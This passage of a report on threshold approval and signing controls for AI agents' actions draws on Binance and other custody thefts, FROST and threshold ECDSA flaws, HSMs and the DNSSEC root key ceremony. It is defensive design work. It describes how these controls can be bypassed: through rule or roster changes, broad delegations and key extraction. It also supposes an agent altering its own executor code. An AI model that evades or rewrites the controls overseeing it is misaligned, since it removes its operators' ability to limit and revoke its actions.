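A cruder check, such as refusing to release more than a tenth of the reserves in a day, would have led signers to reject the withdrawal even if nobody knew about the bug. The withdrawal removed about 95 per cent of the federation's bitcoin and left 197 bitcoin to back 4,205 tokens. Liquid's ordinary route could release almost everything at once. Its delay of about 56 days applied only to an emergency route that needed two of three backup keys.

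The sender claimed to be a "white hat", someone who breaks into systems to expose their flaws, and still held nearly all the bitcoin the next morning. The signing rule had the same weakness whatever the sender's motive.

Automated signers for an agent's releases can fail in the same way. Suppose five review programs all look up test results in the same database before signing. A false record that the tests passed will produce five valid signatures, even if none of the programs' keys or servers is compromised. At least some of the signers should run the tests themselves or get the results from another source.

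### Permissions that do not need the threshold

On 16 November 2026, a thief took $6.45 million from an account on Safe without meeting its threshold. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) relies on one blockchain analyst, who attributes the theft to a compromised or misconfigured add-on called Zodiac Roles. The add-on allows an account's owners to let a person or a bot carry out certain transactions with a single signature. If the analyst is right, the multisignature contract worked properly but did not apply to these transactions.

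This case is especially relevant to AI agents because an owner who wants an agent to pay small bills without collecting signatures would use this kind of add-on. The arrangement is reasonable if the permission is narrow. An agent that may pay up to $1,000 a day to three named suppliers can lose at most $30,000 in 30 days, and a thief would also have to control a supplier's account to receive the money. If the agent may transfer any amount to anyone, the threshold no longer protects the funds.

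Permissions can also combine in ways their owners did not intend. At Binance, the compromised Ethereum wallet could send instructions to another Binance wallet, and the thieves used this access to take a further 823 million USDC, a digital dollar. A company should therefore check everything that each permission gives access to, directly or through other permissions.

The permission to deploy containers at Binance should be limited in the same way. If it had covered only systems that could not contact the signing service, the attackers would have needed another way in. They might have found one, since they controlled several engineers' devices, but Binance might have detected the attempt. The permission should also expire, so that access an engineer needs for one afternoon does not still work nine days later.

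### Who can change the rules

An administrator who controls the approval system can bypass a company's 3-of-5 rule without anyone else's approval. She can add three keys of her own to the list of approvers, reduce the threshold to one, reclassify production releases as routine, or install a version of the executor that doesn't count approvals.

Changes to the roster, the policy, the threshold or the executor's software therefore need at least as much protection as the actions they govern. There is a good argument for more, because a single malicious change to the rules can authorise any number of malicious actions later. The software company might require four of its five approvers and a day's delay for such changes. Given what happened at Binance, this stricter rule should also cover deploying a program next to the signing service.

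Removing signers can give an intruder control. Suppose the rule requires a majority and an intruder has two of the five keys. If the intruder gets two honest signers removed, three remain, a majority is two, and the stolen keys are enough. Fixing the threshold at three prevents this, but the rule becomes 3-of-3, so the intruder can block every release by refusing to sign. One sensible compromise is to let a single person suspend a suspicious key for a day, but require the quorum to remove or replace it. Suspending a key should never reduce the number of signatures required.

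The executor must also learn about legitimate changes without relying on the service that brings it the signatures, so Schrock's rule requires it to obtain the policy and the directory of approvers from its own authenticated sources. Each approver's signature also covers a digest of the policy in force. If a bundle of signatures comes with a different policy, the executor rejects the bundle before counting any signatures. Including the correct policy does not give a bundle any authority. Approvals collected under an old version of the policy do not count under a new one, so a request that is partway through approval when the roster changes has to start again.

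An independent source is of little use if one administrator can write to it. It is better to install the first policy on the executor by hand and have the executor accept a new policy only when enough of the current policy's approvers have signed it.

An intruder who cannot forge a policy may still supply an old one with valid signatures that lists an employee who has since been dismissed. The executor should store the highest version number it has received and reject anything lower. Policies should also expire, because otherwise an intruder could keep an old policy in force by withholding the new version. Schrock acknowledges that offline checking can confirm that signatures match a given policy and set of keys, but not that the approvers are still enrolled.

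If an agent writes software and the executor's code is in the same repository as the company's product, the agent could change the executor in an ordinary release, perhaps by mistake. Keeping the executor's code in a separate repository that the agent cannot access makes such a change harder to miss.

### Limits on what a valid quorum can do

In Schrock's draft, a satisfied quorum is evidence of approval, and the executor separately decides whether to authorise the action. The executor can therefore enforce limits that apply however many valid signatures arrive. Such limits work against colluding signers, deceived signers and an intruder in the signing service, because they do not depend on who signed or why.

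A withdrawal limit has to be enforced somewhere the intruder cannot bypass. If an exchange enforces it only on its customer website, an intruder can avoid the limit by sending requests straight to the signing service. The servers that hold the key shares could enforce it, each keeping its own running total, and some hardware security modules can enforce simple limits.

Binance's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. When the exchange reopened after the theft, it paid out $4.65 billion in the first nine and a half hours, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). That is about $490 million an hour, when many customers wanted their money back. A limit of $500 million an hour would have allowed this average rate. It would also have limited the thieves to $500 million in the first hour, or $2 billion if nobody had stopped them for four hours. Without it, they took most of the $6.3 billion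 in about 20 minutes.

The calculation is optimistic because an average understates activity in busy periods, and an exchange also moves large sums between its own wallets. Exempting those internal transfers from the limit would let an attacker evade it by disguising a theft as one of them. Still, the largest possible loss is roughly the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the attack, so a company can reduce it by lowering the rate or stopping the attack sooner.

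A system that limits amounts also needs a rule for signatures that have no amount. The Ethereum delegation named a program that could control the account, but not a recipient or a sum. Action binding worked in the narrow sense that the signature was valid for exactly one delegation, but that delegation let the thieves move about $2.5 billion in a single transaction. TRM recommends that exchanges reject unexpected delegations. More generally, a signing system should have a list of permitted kinds of action and refuse everything else, including requests it cannot interpret.

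Releases have no dollar value, but the executor can limit how quickly they spread. It might install a new release on 10 of the company's 1,000 servers and wait an hour before continuing. This works well against a fault that crashes servers, but less well against a release that steals data, because one server may be able to read the whole customer database.

Companies can also limit losses by keeping most assets out of the system's reach. Exchanges keep part of their customers' funds offline, where an intruder in the hot-wallet signing service cannot spend them. This separation probably prevented a far larger loss at Binance, which lost about 4.4 per cent of the assets it held, according to The Block. A company can likewise keep a week's expenses in an agent's payment account instead of a year's.

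In *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* (2026), Jonathan Alexander of the security firm OpenZeppelin asks why exchanges lack circuit breakers. These automatic stops could contain an intruder who has taken over one engineer's computer. He says some in the industry wrongly see such controls as censorship. A company has no such objection to limiting its own agent, although its staff may object when a limit blocks legitimate work.

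### Delays and vetoes

A limit reduces what an attacker can take before somebody notices, and a delay gives people time to notice before the action happens. Even a short delay might have helped Binance. The XRP and Solana transfers came first and were worth about $392 million, or 6 per cent of the total by TRM's count. An internal alert followed. The Bitcoin wallet lost $1.47 billion at 20:20 UTC, at about the time of the alert, and the large Ethereum theft came four minutes later. If transfers of that size had needed to wait an hour, Binance's staff could have cancelled them after the alert.

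The delay works only if it applies to every route. An intruder who controls the signing service could also hide a pending action from the service's normal users, so the executor should publish its queue of pending actions through a separate channel. Approvers should also receive notices that do not pass through the signing service.

One approver should be able to cancel a release, because waiting for a quorum would use up the delay. But then anybody with one stolen key can block every release. The company can reduce this risk by letting four of the five approvers override a veto. Three colluders could still approve a malicious release, but if either honest approver vetoed it, the colluders would need one of the two honest approvers to help override the veto.

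Urgent security fixes are the main difficulty. A day's delay could leave a known hole open while attackers exploit it, but if urgent releases are exempt, an attacker could label a malicious release urgent. Exempting a return to any earlier version is also risky, even though the company has already approved that code, because an attacker might choose a version with a known hole. The company could exempt only a return to the version that was running immediately before, provided that nobody has withdrawn it for security reasons.

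### Revocation should be easier than approval

Binance suspended withdrawals after it detected the theft, but this did not stop the transfers on Ethereum because the delegation was recorded on the blockchain and worked independently of Binance's withdrawal system. The thieves could keep taking new deposits without another signature from Binance, and did so several times. Binance cancelled the delegation at 00:10 UTC, almost four hours after the first large Ethereum transfer. Oza, Araneo and Rothschild (2026), in *Shifting Crypto Fund Management Risks After Binance Hack*, likewise note that the first transfers took a few minutes, while full containment took nearly four hours.

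Multi-party signing, which was meant to make unauthorised transfers difficult, contributed to the delay because no single key could cancel the delegation immediately. Binance's staff had to design and carry out a special procedure, according to Finance.ua.

This delay cost less than the original failure. The first large transfer on Ethereum took about $2.5 billion of the $3.79 billion lost there, so faster revocation after that transfer could have saved at most about $1.3 billion.

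A company can avoid the conflict by requiring fewer people to remove authority than to grant it. Suppose the five approvers respond to a night-time alarm after 5, 20, 45, 90 and 240 minutes. Access can be revoked after 5 minutes if one approver is enough, but only after 45 if three are needed. A mistaken revocation usually causes an interruption, which the quorum can end by restoring access. The emergency power to revoke should be narrower where an interruption is itself dangerous, for instance in a hospital's systems.

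TRM advises exchanges to test a revocation process and approve it beforehand. A revocation signed in advance would soon become useless for a busy Ethereum wallet, because a signed change to a delegation must contain the account's current transaction count, which changes constantly. Instead, the servers that hold the shares could have a standing rule to sign a new revocation when any one authorised person requests it. That rule must cover only the removal of a delegation, because a general emergency power to sign would give an intruder another way around the threshold.

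The software company needs to reach every place where a permission can take effect, because switching off the approval tool does not cancel a cloud credential that the agent already has or remove a back door that an earlier release installed. Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if nobody finds them. Rehearsals can also help, since they may reveal that the person who can revoke the agent's access depends on the system that the intruder has taken over.

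### What can be undone

Some actions can still be reversed or contained after every other protection has failed. Binance reported on 3 November that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, roughly 45 per cent of the $6.34 billion it counted as affected. Freezing an asset stops the thieves from moving it, but does not by itself return it to its owner. Binance also replaced 98 per cent of the affected tokens with its own funds, which protected customers but shifted the loss to the exchange.

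The outcome depended more on which assets the thieves took than on how carefully anyone had approved the transfers. Of the roughly $2.7 billion frozen in TRM's earlier count, $2.67 billion was in stablecoins, digital currencies whose issuers can freeze individual addresses. Bitcoin and Ether have no such issuer, and TRM estimated that the thieves held about $2.4 billion in them.

The timing of the freezes also mattered. The issuers froze the first addresses about an hour after the theft began, and by then the thieves had converted about $786 million of stablecoins into assets that no issuer could freeze. They accepted prices 12 to 26 per cent below the market on some of these trades, presumably because they expected the freezes.

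A software company can often decide in advance how reversible its agent's actions will be. When the agent deletes customer records, the executor can hide them for 30 days before erasing them. When it changes a configuration, the executor can save the old one. Neither measure helps if the agent's credential can also erase the backups, so the backups need a different administrator and a credential the executor does not have. The waiting period must also be longer than the company is likely to take to notice a problem. Sky Mavis, for example, took six days to notice that $625 million was missing from Ronin.

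Reversal helps little once a secret has left the company. Although the company can restore a deleted database from a backup, it cannot recall a copy that a malicious release has sent to an outsider. For releases that can read secret data, it has to rely on narrow permissions and a delay before the code runs.

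## How do storage and distribution of key shares change the attack surface?

A company cannot recall a signing key once somebody has copied it. Splitting the key should force a thief to collect m shares from m places, but the thief has to reach only one machine at some of the stages between creating the key and deleting the shares, which include delivering the shares, using them, backing them up and handing them over.

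For the software company's 3-of-5 key, the count is as follows:

| Stage | What an attacker must reach to get the whole key |
|---|---|
| Generation by a dealer | The dealer's machine |
| Generation by the holders together | Three holders' machines |
| Delivery | Three holders' machines, or one network if the shares travel unencrypted |
| Storage | Three holders' machines |
| Use, if a machine reassembles the key | That one machine |
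| Use, if the holders sign with their shares | Three holders' machines |
| Backup | Three different shares, or one vault if it contains all the backups |
| Replacement of a signer | Three shares, including those that former holders kept |
| Destruction | Three different shares that somebody forgot to delete |

These figures assume that no single takeover reaches several holders and that the software has no flaws.

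### A dealer who knows the whole key

Shamir's method relies on a dealer, so one machine knows the whole key when it creates the shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes this setup in an appendix. The holders must trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them afterwards, and they cannot verify that it does any of this. An intruder on the dealer's machine while it holds the key can take it, however well the five holders guard their shares later.

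The holders can at least check that their shares are correct. A faulty or malicious dealer might send one holder a point that isn't on the same curve as the others, and the company might discover this only when it needs that holder in an emergency. The dealer therefore publishes a commitment to each number that defines the curve, computed in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Each holder checks their share against the commitments, and all the holders confirm that they received the same commitments.

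A company can make a dealer reasonably safe by running it on an offline computer in front of witnesses and destroying the disk afterwards. The whole key then exists for a few minutes instead of years.

### Generating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder acts as the dealer for a random number of their own, and the key is the sum of those numbers. For a 3-of-5 key, a typical procedure is:

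1. Each holder draws a random parabola. Its value at x = 0 is that holder's contribution to the key.
2. Each holder computes commitments to the three numbers that define the parabola, and publishes a digest of these commitments.
3. Once all five digests are public, the holders publish the commitments, and everybody checks them against the digests.
4. Each holder sends every other holder one point on the parabola over an encrypted channel.
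5. Each holder checks the four points received against the senders' commitments. If a check fails, the procedure stops and the company investigates.
6. Each holder adds up those four points and the matching point on their own parabola. The total is the holder's key share. Anyone can compute the public key from the commitments.

A 2-of-3 example modulo 17 uses lines instead of parabolas. Suppose the three holders draw 4 + 2x, 6 + 5x and 12 + 13x. The lines add up to 22 + 20x, which is 5 + 3x modulo 17, the line the dealer drew in the earlier example of Shamir's method. At x = 1, the first holder gets the values 6, 11 and 8 modulo 17, which add up to 25, or 8 modulo 17. This is the same share as before, but nobody has seen the secret 5.

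The check in the fifth step can use powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps. The first holder commits to 4 and 2 by publishing 8⁴ = 79 and 8² = 64. The third holder should receive the point 4 + 2·3 = 10, and can confirm that 8¹⁰ and 79·64³ are both 93. A false point of 11 would give 8¹¹ = 23 instead of 93, so the third holder would notice. Anybody could find the secret here by trying all 17 possibilities, but that is infeasible with the much larger numbers used in practice.

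The digests in the second step stop the last holder from looking at everyone else's commitments and then choosing a contribution that steers the result. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) proposes a custody design with a similar setup. The design requires this ordering, at least one honest contributor, and a way to make everybody agree on the curves.

Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed that several implementations left out a check, which let one malicious participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to sign. If one holder draws a curve with an x³ term, the sum of the holders' curves has one too, and three points no longer determine it. Three honest holders who then try to sign produce an invalid signature. Counting each holder's published commitments catches this, since a parabola has exactly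 three. A company can also make test signatures with different groups of three before it relies on a new key.

Even without a dealer, the holders need to encrypt the points they exchange. The five holders exchange 20 points, and an eavesdropper who read them all would have four points on each parabola, one more than needed to reconstruct it. Removing the dealer also doesn't help if one cloud account controls all five machines, as at Multichain, or if all five run the same malicious program.

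### Signing without rebuilding the key

If the company rebuilds the key on one machine for each of 200 releases a year, an intruder who controls that machine during any one of them gets the key. Rebuilding may be acceptable for a key that the company uses once in an emergency, but it defeats the purpose of splitting a key that the company uses routinely.

FROST, the protocol in RFC 9591, produces the signature without rebuilding the key. In an ordinary Schnorr signature, the signer has a secret key s and picks a nonce r, a random number for one-time use. The signer hashes a public version of the nonce, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of the public version of the nonce and

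z = r + c·s.

This formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers, so several people can compute it in parts. FROST does so in two rounds:

1. Each signer picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends commitments to them to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks that their own commitments are on the list and returns

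zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c.

Here sᵢ is the signer's key share, and λᵢ is its weight when the shares combine. In the 2-of-3 example, the secret is 2·f(1) − f(2), so the weights of the first two holders are 2 and −1. The binding factor ρᵢ is a hash that depends on the message, the public key, the signer's identifier and all the commitments. It ties the contribution to one message and one group of signers, which blocks forgery attacks that worked against similar earlier schemes.

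The coordinator adds the contributions. Because the weighted shares add up to s, the total is an ordinary z. Suppose the first two holders have shares 8 and 11, their nonce terms dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ are 3 and 6, and c is 4. The first returns 3 + 2·8·4 = 67, or 16 modulo 17. The second returns 6 − 11·4 = −38, or 13 modulo 17. These add up to 29, or 12 modulo 17. Someone with the whole key would compute (3 + 6) + 4·5 = 29, the same result.

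The coordinator learns no secret, and Connolly and colleagues state that even a corrupt coordinator with m − 1 corrupt signers cannot forge a signature. But the coordinator supplies the message, so Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they sign.

Signers must also delete each nonce after use. Each signer's contribution is an equation whose only unknowns are the nonces and the key share. If a signer reuses nonces, the other participants get more equations in the same unknowns, and with enough of them they can solve for the share. An honest administrator can cause reuse by restoring a signing server from a backup that contains old nonces, so backups should never include nonces.

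One invalid contribution makes the whole signature invalid. The coordinator can check each contribution against that signer's public information and identify who sent the bad one, but the protocol has no remedy for a signer who doesn't respond. An add-on called ROAST lets signing continue despite such signers. RFC 9591 represents the consensus of a research group and is not an internet standard.

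### Backups, departures and deletion

Each backup of a key share gives attackers another place to steal it from. In the earlier illustration, each of five signers had an independent 5 per cent chance of compromise in a year, and a 3-of-5 rule failed about 0.12 per cent of the time. If each signer also keeps a backup that is equally easy to steal, the chance that an attacker gets a given share rises to 9.75 per cent, and the chance that an attacker gets at least three rises to about 0.8 per cent, nearly seven times the original figure. If an administrator puts all five backups in one vault, an intruder can get enough shares to sign by breaking into that vault alone.

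A 3-of-5 scheme survives the loss of two shares, so the company may not need backups. It can replace a lost share while three holders still have theirs. If three shares are lost, it can install a new public key on the executor. The owner of assets on a blockchain can't do this, because nobody can move the assets without the original key. Custody firms' advice to keep careful backups therefore applies less strongly to a deployment key.

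When an approver leaves, the remaining holders can jointly compute a new point on the same curve for the successor without rebuilding the key. But the departing approver's share still works, so a 3-of-5 scheme becomes 3-of-6. After three such replacements it is 3-of-8, and three former employees could rebuild the key without help from any current one. To prevent this, the company has to refresh the shares of everybody who stays or replace the key.

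Attackers can also target re-sharing, the procedure for changing shares. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes one such attack. If some holders switch to new shares while others keep old ones, fewer than three matching shares may remain. Holders should delete their old shares only after everyone has confirmed the new ones.

To destroy the key, the company must delete every copy of at least three of the five shares, including backups and any that former employees kept, and it can't verify that it has done so. Configuring the executor to reject the public key is more reliable, and the company can do it in one place.

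### When one participant can take the whole key

A threshold scheme prevents fewer than m signers from forging a signature only if its protocol is sound and the software implements it correctly. Threshold versions of ECDSA, the signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, have repeatedly had flaws in the protocol or the software.

ECDSA is awkward to split because signers must multiply secret numbers without revealing them to one another, often by computing on encrypted values, whereas FROST's signers only have to add. Each ECDSA signer must therefore supply zero-knowledge proofs that its hidden values have the right form. If a check is missing, a malicious signer can submit a malformed value and learn something about the other shares from the responses.

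Aumasson and Shlomovits grouped their attacks on threshold ECDSA programs into three classes: sabotaging re-sharing, using other participants as an oracle for the secret key, and exploiting a leak in the step that converts products of secrets into sums. Their earlier talk, *Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation*, described the effect as compromised private keys or leaked key bits.

In 2023, the custody technology company Fireblocks announced BitForge, a set of flaws that included one in the specifications of GG18 and GG20, two widely used protocols, so even programs that followed the specifications were vulnerable. Each participant generates a large number called a modulus for encryption, and the others did not check that it had no small factors. According to an advisory reproduced by Miggo, a participant with a malformed modulus could steal the other shares in as few as 16 signing attempts.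 BitForge also included a flaw in programs for another protocol, Lindell17, which Fireblocks attributes to wallet providers who departed from the published design in how they handled failed signatures. In *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023) report attacks that needed one, 16, 256 and a million signatures.

In the same year, the security firm Verichains described TSSHOCK, an attack that let one malicious member recover the key in most of the open-source programs it examined. Its demonstrations on popular wallets needed one or two signatures. Several security audits had missed the problem. The weakness lay in a proof that a participant's values are correctly related, which a cheater can forge if a program implements it badly. A cheater can pass one round of the proof by guessing a single bit, so Verichains specifies at least 80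 rounds, which reduces the chance of guessing correctly in every round to at most one in 2⁸⁰.

Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities after these repairs. Developers fixed GG18 in one popular library by adding proofs from a newer protocol, CGGMP21. *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* (Varlakov, November 2025) disclosed two vulnerabilities in that protocol. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, a library for CGGMP21's successor, CGGMP24, lacked a check, which let a single malicious signer reconstruct the full key. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists this flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

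Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) reported that in some programs that multiply secrets by a different method, a participant could recover the key by causing failures and observing which attempts succeeded.

| Class of flaw | Examples | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol omits a necessary proof | GG18 and GG20 (BitForge) | One participant gets the key | Prove that each modulus is the product of two large primes |
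| The program checks a proof badly | TSSHOCK, CGGMP24 library | One participant gets the key | Correct the check and upgrade the library |
| The program carries on after a failure | Lindell17 programs (BitForge), oblivious transfer | Failures gradually reveal the key | Stop after a failed check and exclude the cheater |
| Holders change shares without confirmation | Re-sharing attack | Too few matching shares remain | Keep the old shares until everyone confirms |
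| Nobody checks the degree of a curve | Key generation flaw of 2024 | Three holders can't sign | Count the commitments |

When one participant can extract the key, adding signers makes the company less safe. If each of five signers has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, an intruder has a 22.6 per cent chance of controlling at least one, compared with 5 per cent for a single key on one equally well-guarded machine. This comparison somewhat overstates the added risk, because some of these attacks work only if the intruder is already present when the holders generate the key, and others need many signatures.

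Companies also need to install the fixes. THORChain, a network for exchanging assets between blockchains, ran an old copy of a threshold library without later security patches, according to an analysis by the researcher Banteg that Blockworks reported. In Banteg's account, the attack begins when a malicious node gets a bad key accepted during setup. A patch does not help if an attacker has already taken the key. After an earlier break of GG18 and GG20, Ledger's *Alpha-Rays* (2021) recommended creating new wallets wherever the software had been vulnerable.

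Some errors in published proofs do not lead to theft. Segev (2026) found in *On the Statistical vs. Computational Security of the DKLs23 Multiparty ECDSA Protocol* that the protocol lacks the security its designers claimed against attackers with unlimited computing power. It remains secure against attackers with realistic computing power, and a small change restores the stronger guarantee.

Most of this evidence comes from attacks demonstrated on digital-asset wallets, but it applies directly to a company that uses the same libraries for a deployment key, since the attacks don't depend on what the key signs. A company that controls its executor has an advantage over wallets, whose blockchains require ECDSA, because it can usually choose FROST with Ed25519 (a common signature format) or avoid shares altogether.

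### Separate keys compared with key shares

| | Separate keys | Key shares |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The signatures show it | An ordinary threshold signature does not, so the company depends on logs |
| Revocation | The executor removes one public key | The other holders refresh their shares, or the company replaces the key |
| Backup | Rarely necessary, since a signer can enrol a new key | More important, since losing n − m + 1 shares destroys the key |
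| Protocol complexity | Signers work alone and the executor counts | Signers need joint key generation, and usually several rounds and careful handling of nonces |
| What m thefts yield | Signatures until the company removes one of the stolen keys | The whole key, until the executor rejects its public key |

Separate keys are the better default for a company whose executor can count signatures, because key shares depend on more code that the company can't easily check.

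Some newer schemes may narrow the accountability gap. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a threshold protocol with an extension that binds the quorum's identity to a signature in a standard format. This description comes from the company that developed the protocol.

### Preparing for quantum computers

An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could compute a Schnorr or ECDSA signing key from its public key without obtaining any key shares. Ethereum IPTF rates this risk as high for threshold signing, particularly for long-lived custody keys. Separate Schnorr or ECDSA keys would also be vulnerable. Porechna cites a US executive order of June 2026 that requires important federal systems to adopt post-quantum signatures, which should resist quantum computers, by the end of 2031. The order also extends post-quantum requirements to federal contractors.

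Signers with separate keys can switch to post-quantum signatures one at a time. Each generates a key for a standard scheme, such as ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, and the company updates the executor's list. Splitting a post-quantum key among signers is much harder. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026), a survey, finds few schemes that do this, and they often have larger keys or signatures, or take longer to sign. ML-DSA relies on lattices, a kind of mathematical grid, and some of its steps can't be broken into sums the way Schnorr signing can. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, and Porechna cites a result that any threshold protocol for such signatures must compute the hash function jointly among the signers, which requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

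Lattice schemes have made more progress. At a conference in August 2026, Celi, del Pino and colleagues presented what they call the first threshold scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA (*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*). Certificate authorities and digital currencies need this compatibility so that existing verifiers accept their signatures, as Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues note in *Quorus*.

Porechna proposes to leave the signature unsplit. Each signer uses an ordinary key, and the group separately produces a "threshold seal" from shared secrets. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the design works like this:

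1. The signers jointly generate a stock of secret pairs, k₁ and k₂, without a dealer. Each signer stores a share of every pair, and the executor stores commitments to those shares. One pair can authorise one action.
2. For a release, everybody computes a number x from the digest of the action and the identifier of the next unused pair.
3. Each signer who approves computes k₁·x + k₂ from their own shares of the pair. They sign this result with their ordinary key, along with the two shares that the executor needs for its check.
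4. The executor verifies three signatures, checks the revealed shares against its commitments, combines the three results into the seal and marks the pair as used.

An attacker who steals three signing keys but no shares cannot authorise anything with a fresh key pair. The attacker must therefore break into more systems if each signer stores the shares apart from the key, for example with the key in a hardware security module and the shares on a server. If a signer keeps both on the same laptop, one break-in captures both.

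The executor has no stored seal to compare with the result, so it relies on the revealed shares, which only somebody with access to the stored ones could supply. Porechna acknowledges that this creates an exception. If three signers have revealed their shares of a pair that the executor has not yet marked as used, a thief with their signing keys can reuse those shares for another action. A company that discovers a stolen key must therefore freeze any unused pairs for which the key's owner has already revealed shares.

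The pairs take little space. For 20 signers and 10,000 actions, each signer sends about 12 megabytes during setup. Tracking the pairs is harder because every system that can carry out the agent's actions must agree on which ones are used. The design also needs custom code in the executor, and it is still at the stage of a company preprint with a demonstration program. Porechna leaves open which production protocol for the joint setup meets all its requirements. A software company could run the custom code more easily than a blockchain user whose account accepts only one native signature, but it would have to decide whether the extra protection against stolen keys justifies the work of tracking pairs.

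*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the final terms for submitting candidate schemes in January 2026. Each full submission must include a technical specification, an open-source implementation, an experimental evaluation and notes on patents. According to NIST, three preview rounds produced 60 write-ups, including FROST, threshold versions of ML-DSA and Falcon, and hash-based designs. At least two of the ML-DSA proposals may involve patents. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after the last preview talks, which took place on 13 October 2026. An analysis phase follows the submissions, so a company that needs post-quantum approvals soon will probably find separate ML-DSA keys easier to obtain than a NIST-reviewed threshold scheme.

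## What do hardware security modules and enclaves add, and where do they stop?

Any program with enough privileges can copy a signing key or key share stored on an ordinary computer. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and is built not to release it. Large HSMs are appliances in data centres, and the security key on an approver's keyring works on the same principle.

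### How an HSM works

When the owner asks for a new key pair, the HSM generates the random numbers itself, keeps the private key and returns only the public key. A program that needs a signature logs in, sends the data to be signed and gets the signature back. Most programs do this through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands for such devices. A good HSM erases its keys if somebody opens the casing.

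Owners still need backups, so an HSM can export its key in encrypted form. Only another HSM with the right decryption key can use the copy.

The login may be a password that a server keeps in a file, or the HSM may require several people to insert smart cards. A card rule such as 3-of-5 usually authorises a session, so it is not threshold approval of each action. After three people switch the device on, it signs whatever the connected computer sends until somebody switches it off. A company buying an HSM with "3-of-5 control" should ask whether three of the five people must approve each action or only the start of the session.

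Some HSMs can also run the owner's rules before they sign. Without such rules, the device often receives only a digest, and it can't distinguish a harmless release from a malicious one by its digest.

### Theft and misuse

An HSM is built to prevent key theft, in which an attacker copies the key. An attacker can still misuse the key by getting the HSM to sign something it shouldn't, usually by taking over a program that is allowed to request signatures. The HSM can't tell a compromised program with a valid login from any other caller. Misuse is probably what happened at Binance, which found no evidence of a leaked key.

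| How the company keeps its deployment key | What an intruder on the calling server gets |
|---|---|
| In a file | The key, which still works after the company removes the intruder |
| In an HSM with a password login | Any signature, until the company removes the intruder |
| In an HSM that needs three cards to switch on | Any signature, but only while the device is on |
| In an HSM that checks three approvals for each action | Signatures only on actions that meet the policy |

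Even an HSM with no rules about what it signs makes recovery easier, because an intruder loses access to the key once they are off the server. But any signatures they have already collected remain valid until they expire, so signatures should expire quickly.

The same limit applies to an agent on a developer's laptop. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposes keeping the agent's keys in the laptop's secure hardware, where malware can't copy them. But most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the design uses a background program that signs only for processes it started. An intruder with administrator rights can defeat this check.

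### Who guards the DNS root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up names, detect forged answers. The chain of signatures begins with one key, the root key signing key. An attacker who could sign with it and also intercept a resolver's traffic could forge an answer for any name.

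The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which is part of the internet coordinating body ICANN, keeps this key in HSMs at two sites. One is in El Segundo, California, and the other, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), is in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides control among several groups:

| Role | Number | What they hold |
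|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | Seven per site | The key to a deposit box that contains their smart card |
| Ceremony administrator | At least two per site | A second key, which every deposit box also needs |
| Safe controller | Two for each safe | The combination of either the HSM safe or the card safe |
| Internal witness | At least two per site | No keys, but the administrator may not enter the ceremony room or safe room alone |
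| Recovery share holder | Seven in total | One share of the key that encrypts the backups |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate an HSM and stay while it is active. Five of the seven recovery holders can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. The officers and recovery holders must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the root zone, so no manager at ICANN or Verisign can order three officers to sign.

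The threshold is weaker against burglars. Every card has the same PIN, which is printed in the public policy document, and all seven cards for a site are in one safe. Someone who broke into that safe and its boxes would have enough cards to activate the HSM, which is in the other safe. The officers' independence would no longer protect the key, and its security would depend on the building, the safes and the alarms. The cards are in tamper-evident bags, so a theft should be noticeable. In its policy, IANA calls undetected theft or unauthorised use "completely unacceptable".

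### A signing ceremony

IANA needs the root key only about four times a year, because the root key signs only a short list of keys. Verisign uses its own key from that list to sign the everyday records. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that the root key's HSM has no network connection, so somebody has to bring each request to it in person.

The procedure sets out the main steps of a signing:

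1. Before the ceremony, Verisign sends a request that lists its keys for the next quarter. IANA computes the request's digest and confirms it with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call.
2. The safe controllers open the safes, and the officers take out their cards.
3. Three officers activate the HSM.
4. The administrator loads the request from portable media, and the signing program checks it.
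5. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the digest aloud, or the program verifies a chain of proof from the previous request.
6. The HSM signs, the administrator exports the result, and the officers' session ends.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) describes the check in the fourth step. The program decodes the request, verifies that Verisign holds the keys listed in it, and compares the request with the result of the previous ceremony. It rejects dates in the past or too far ahead. Under the policy, no signature may be valid for longer than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future. If the check works, a misused session therefore can't produce signatures that last for years.

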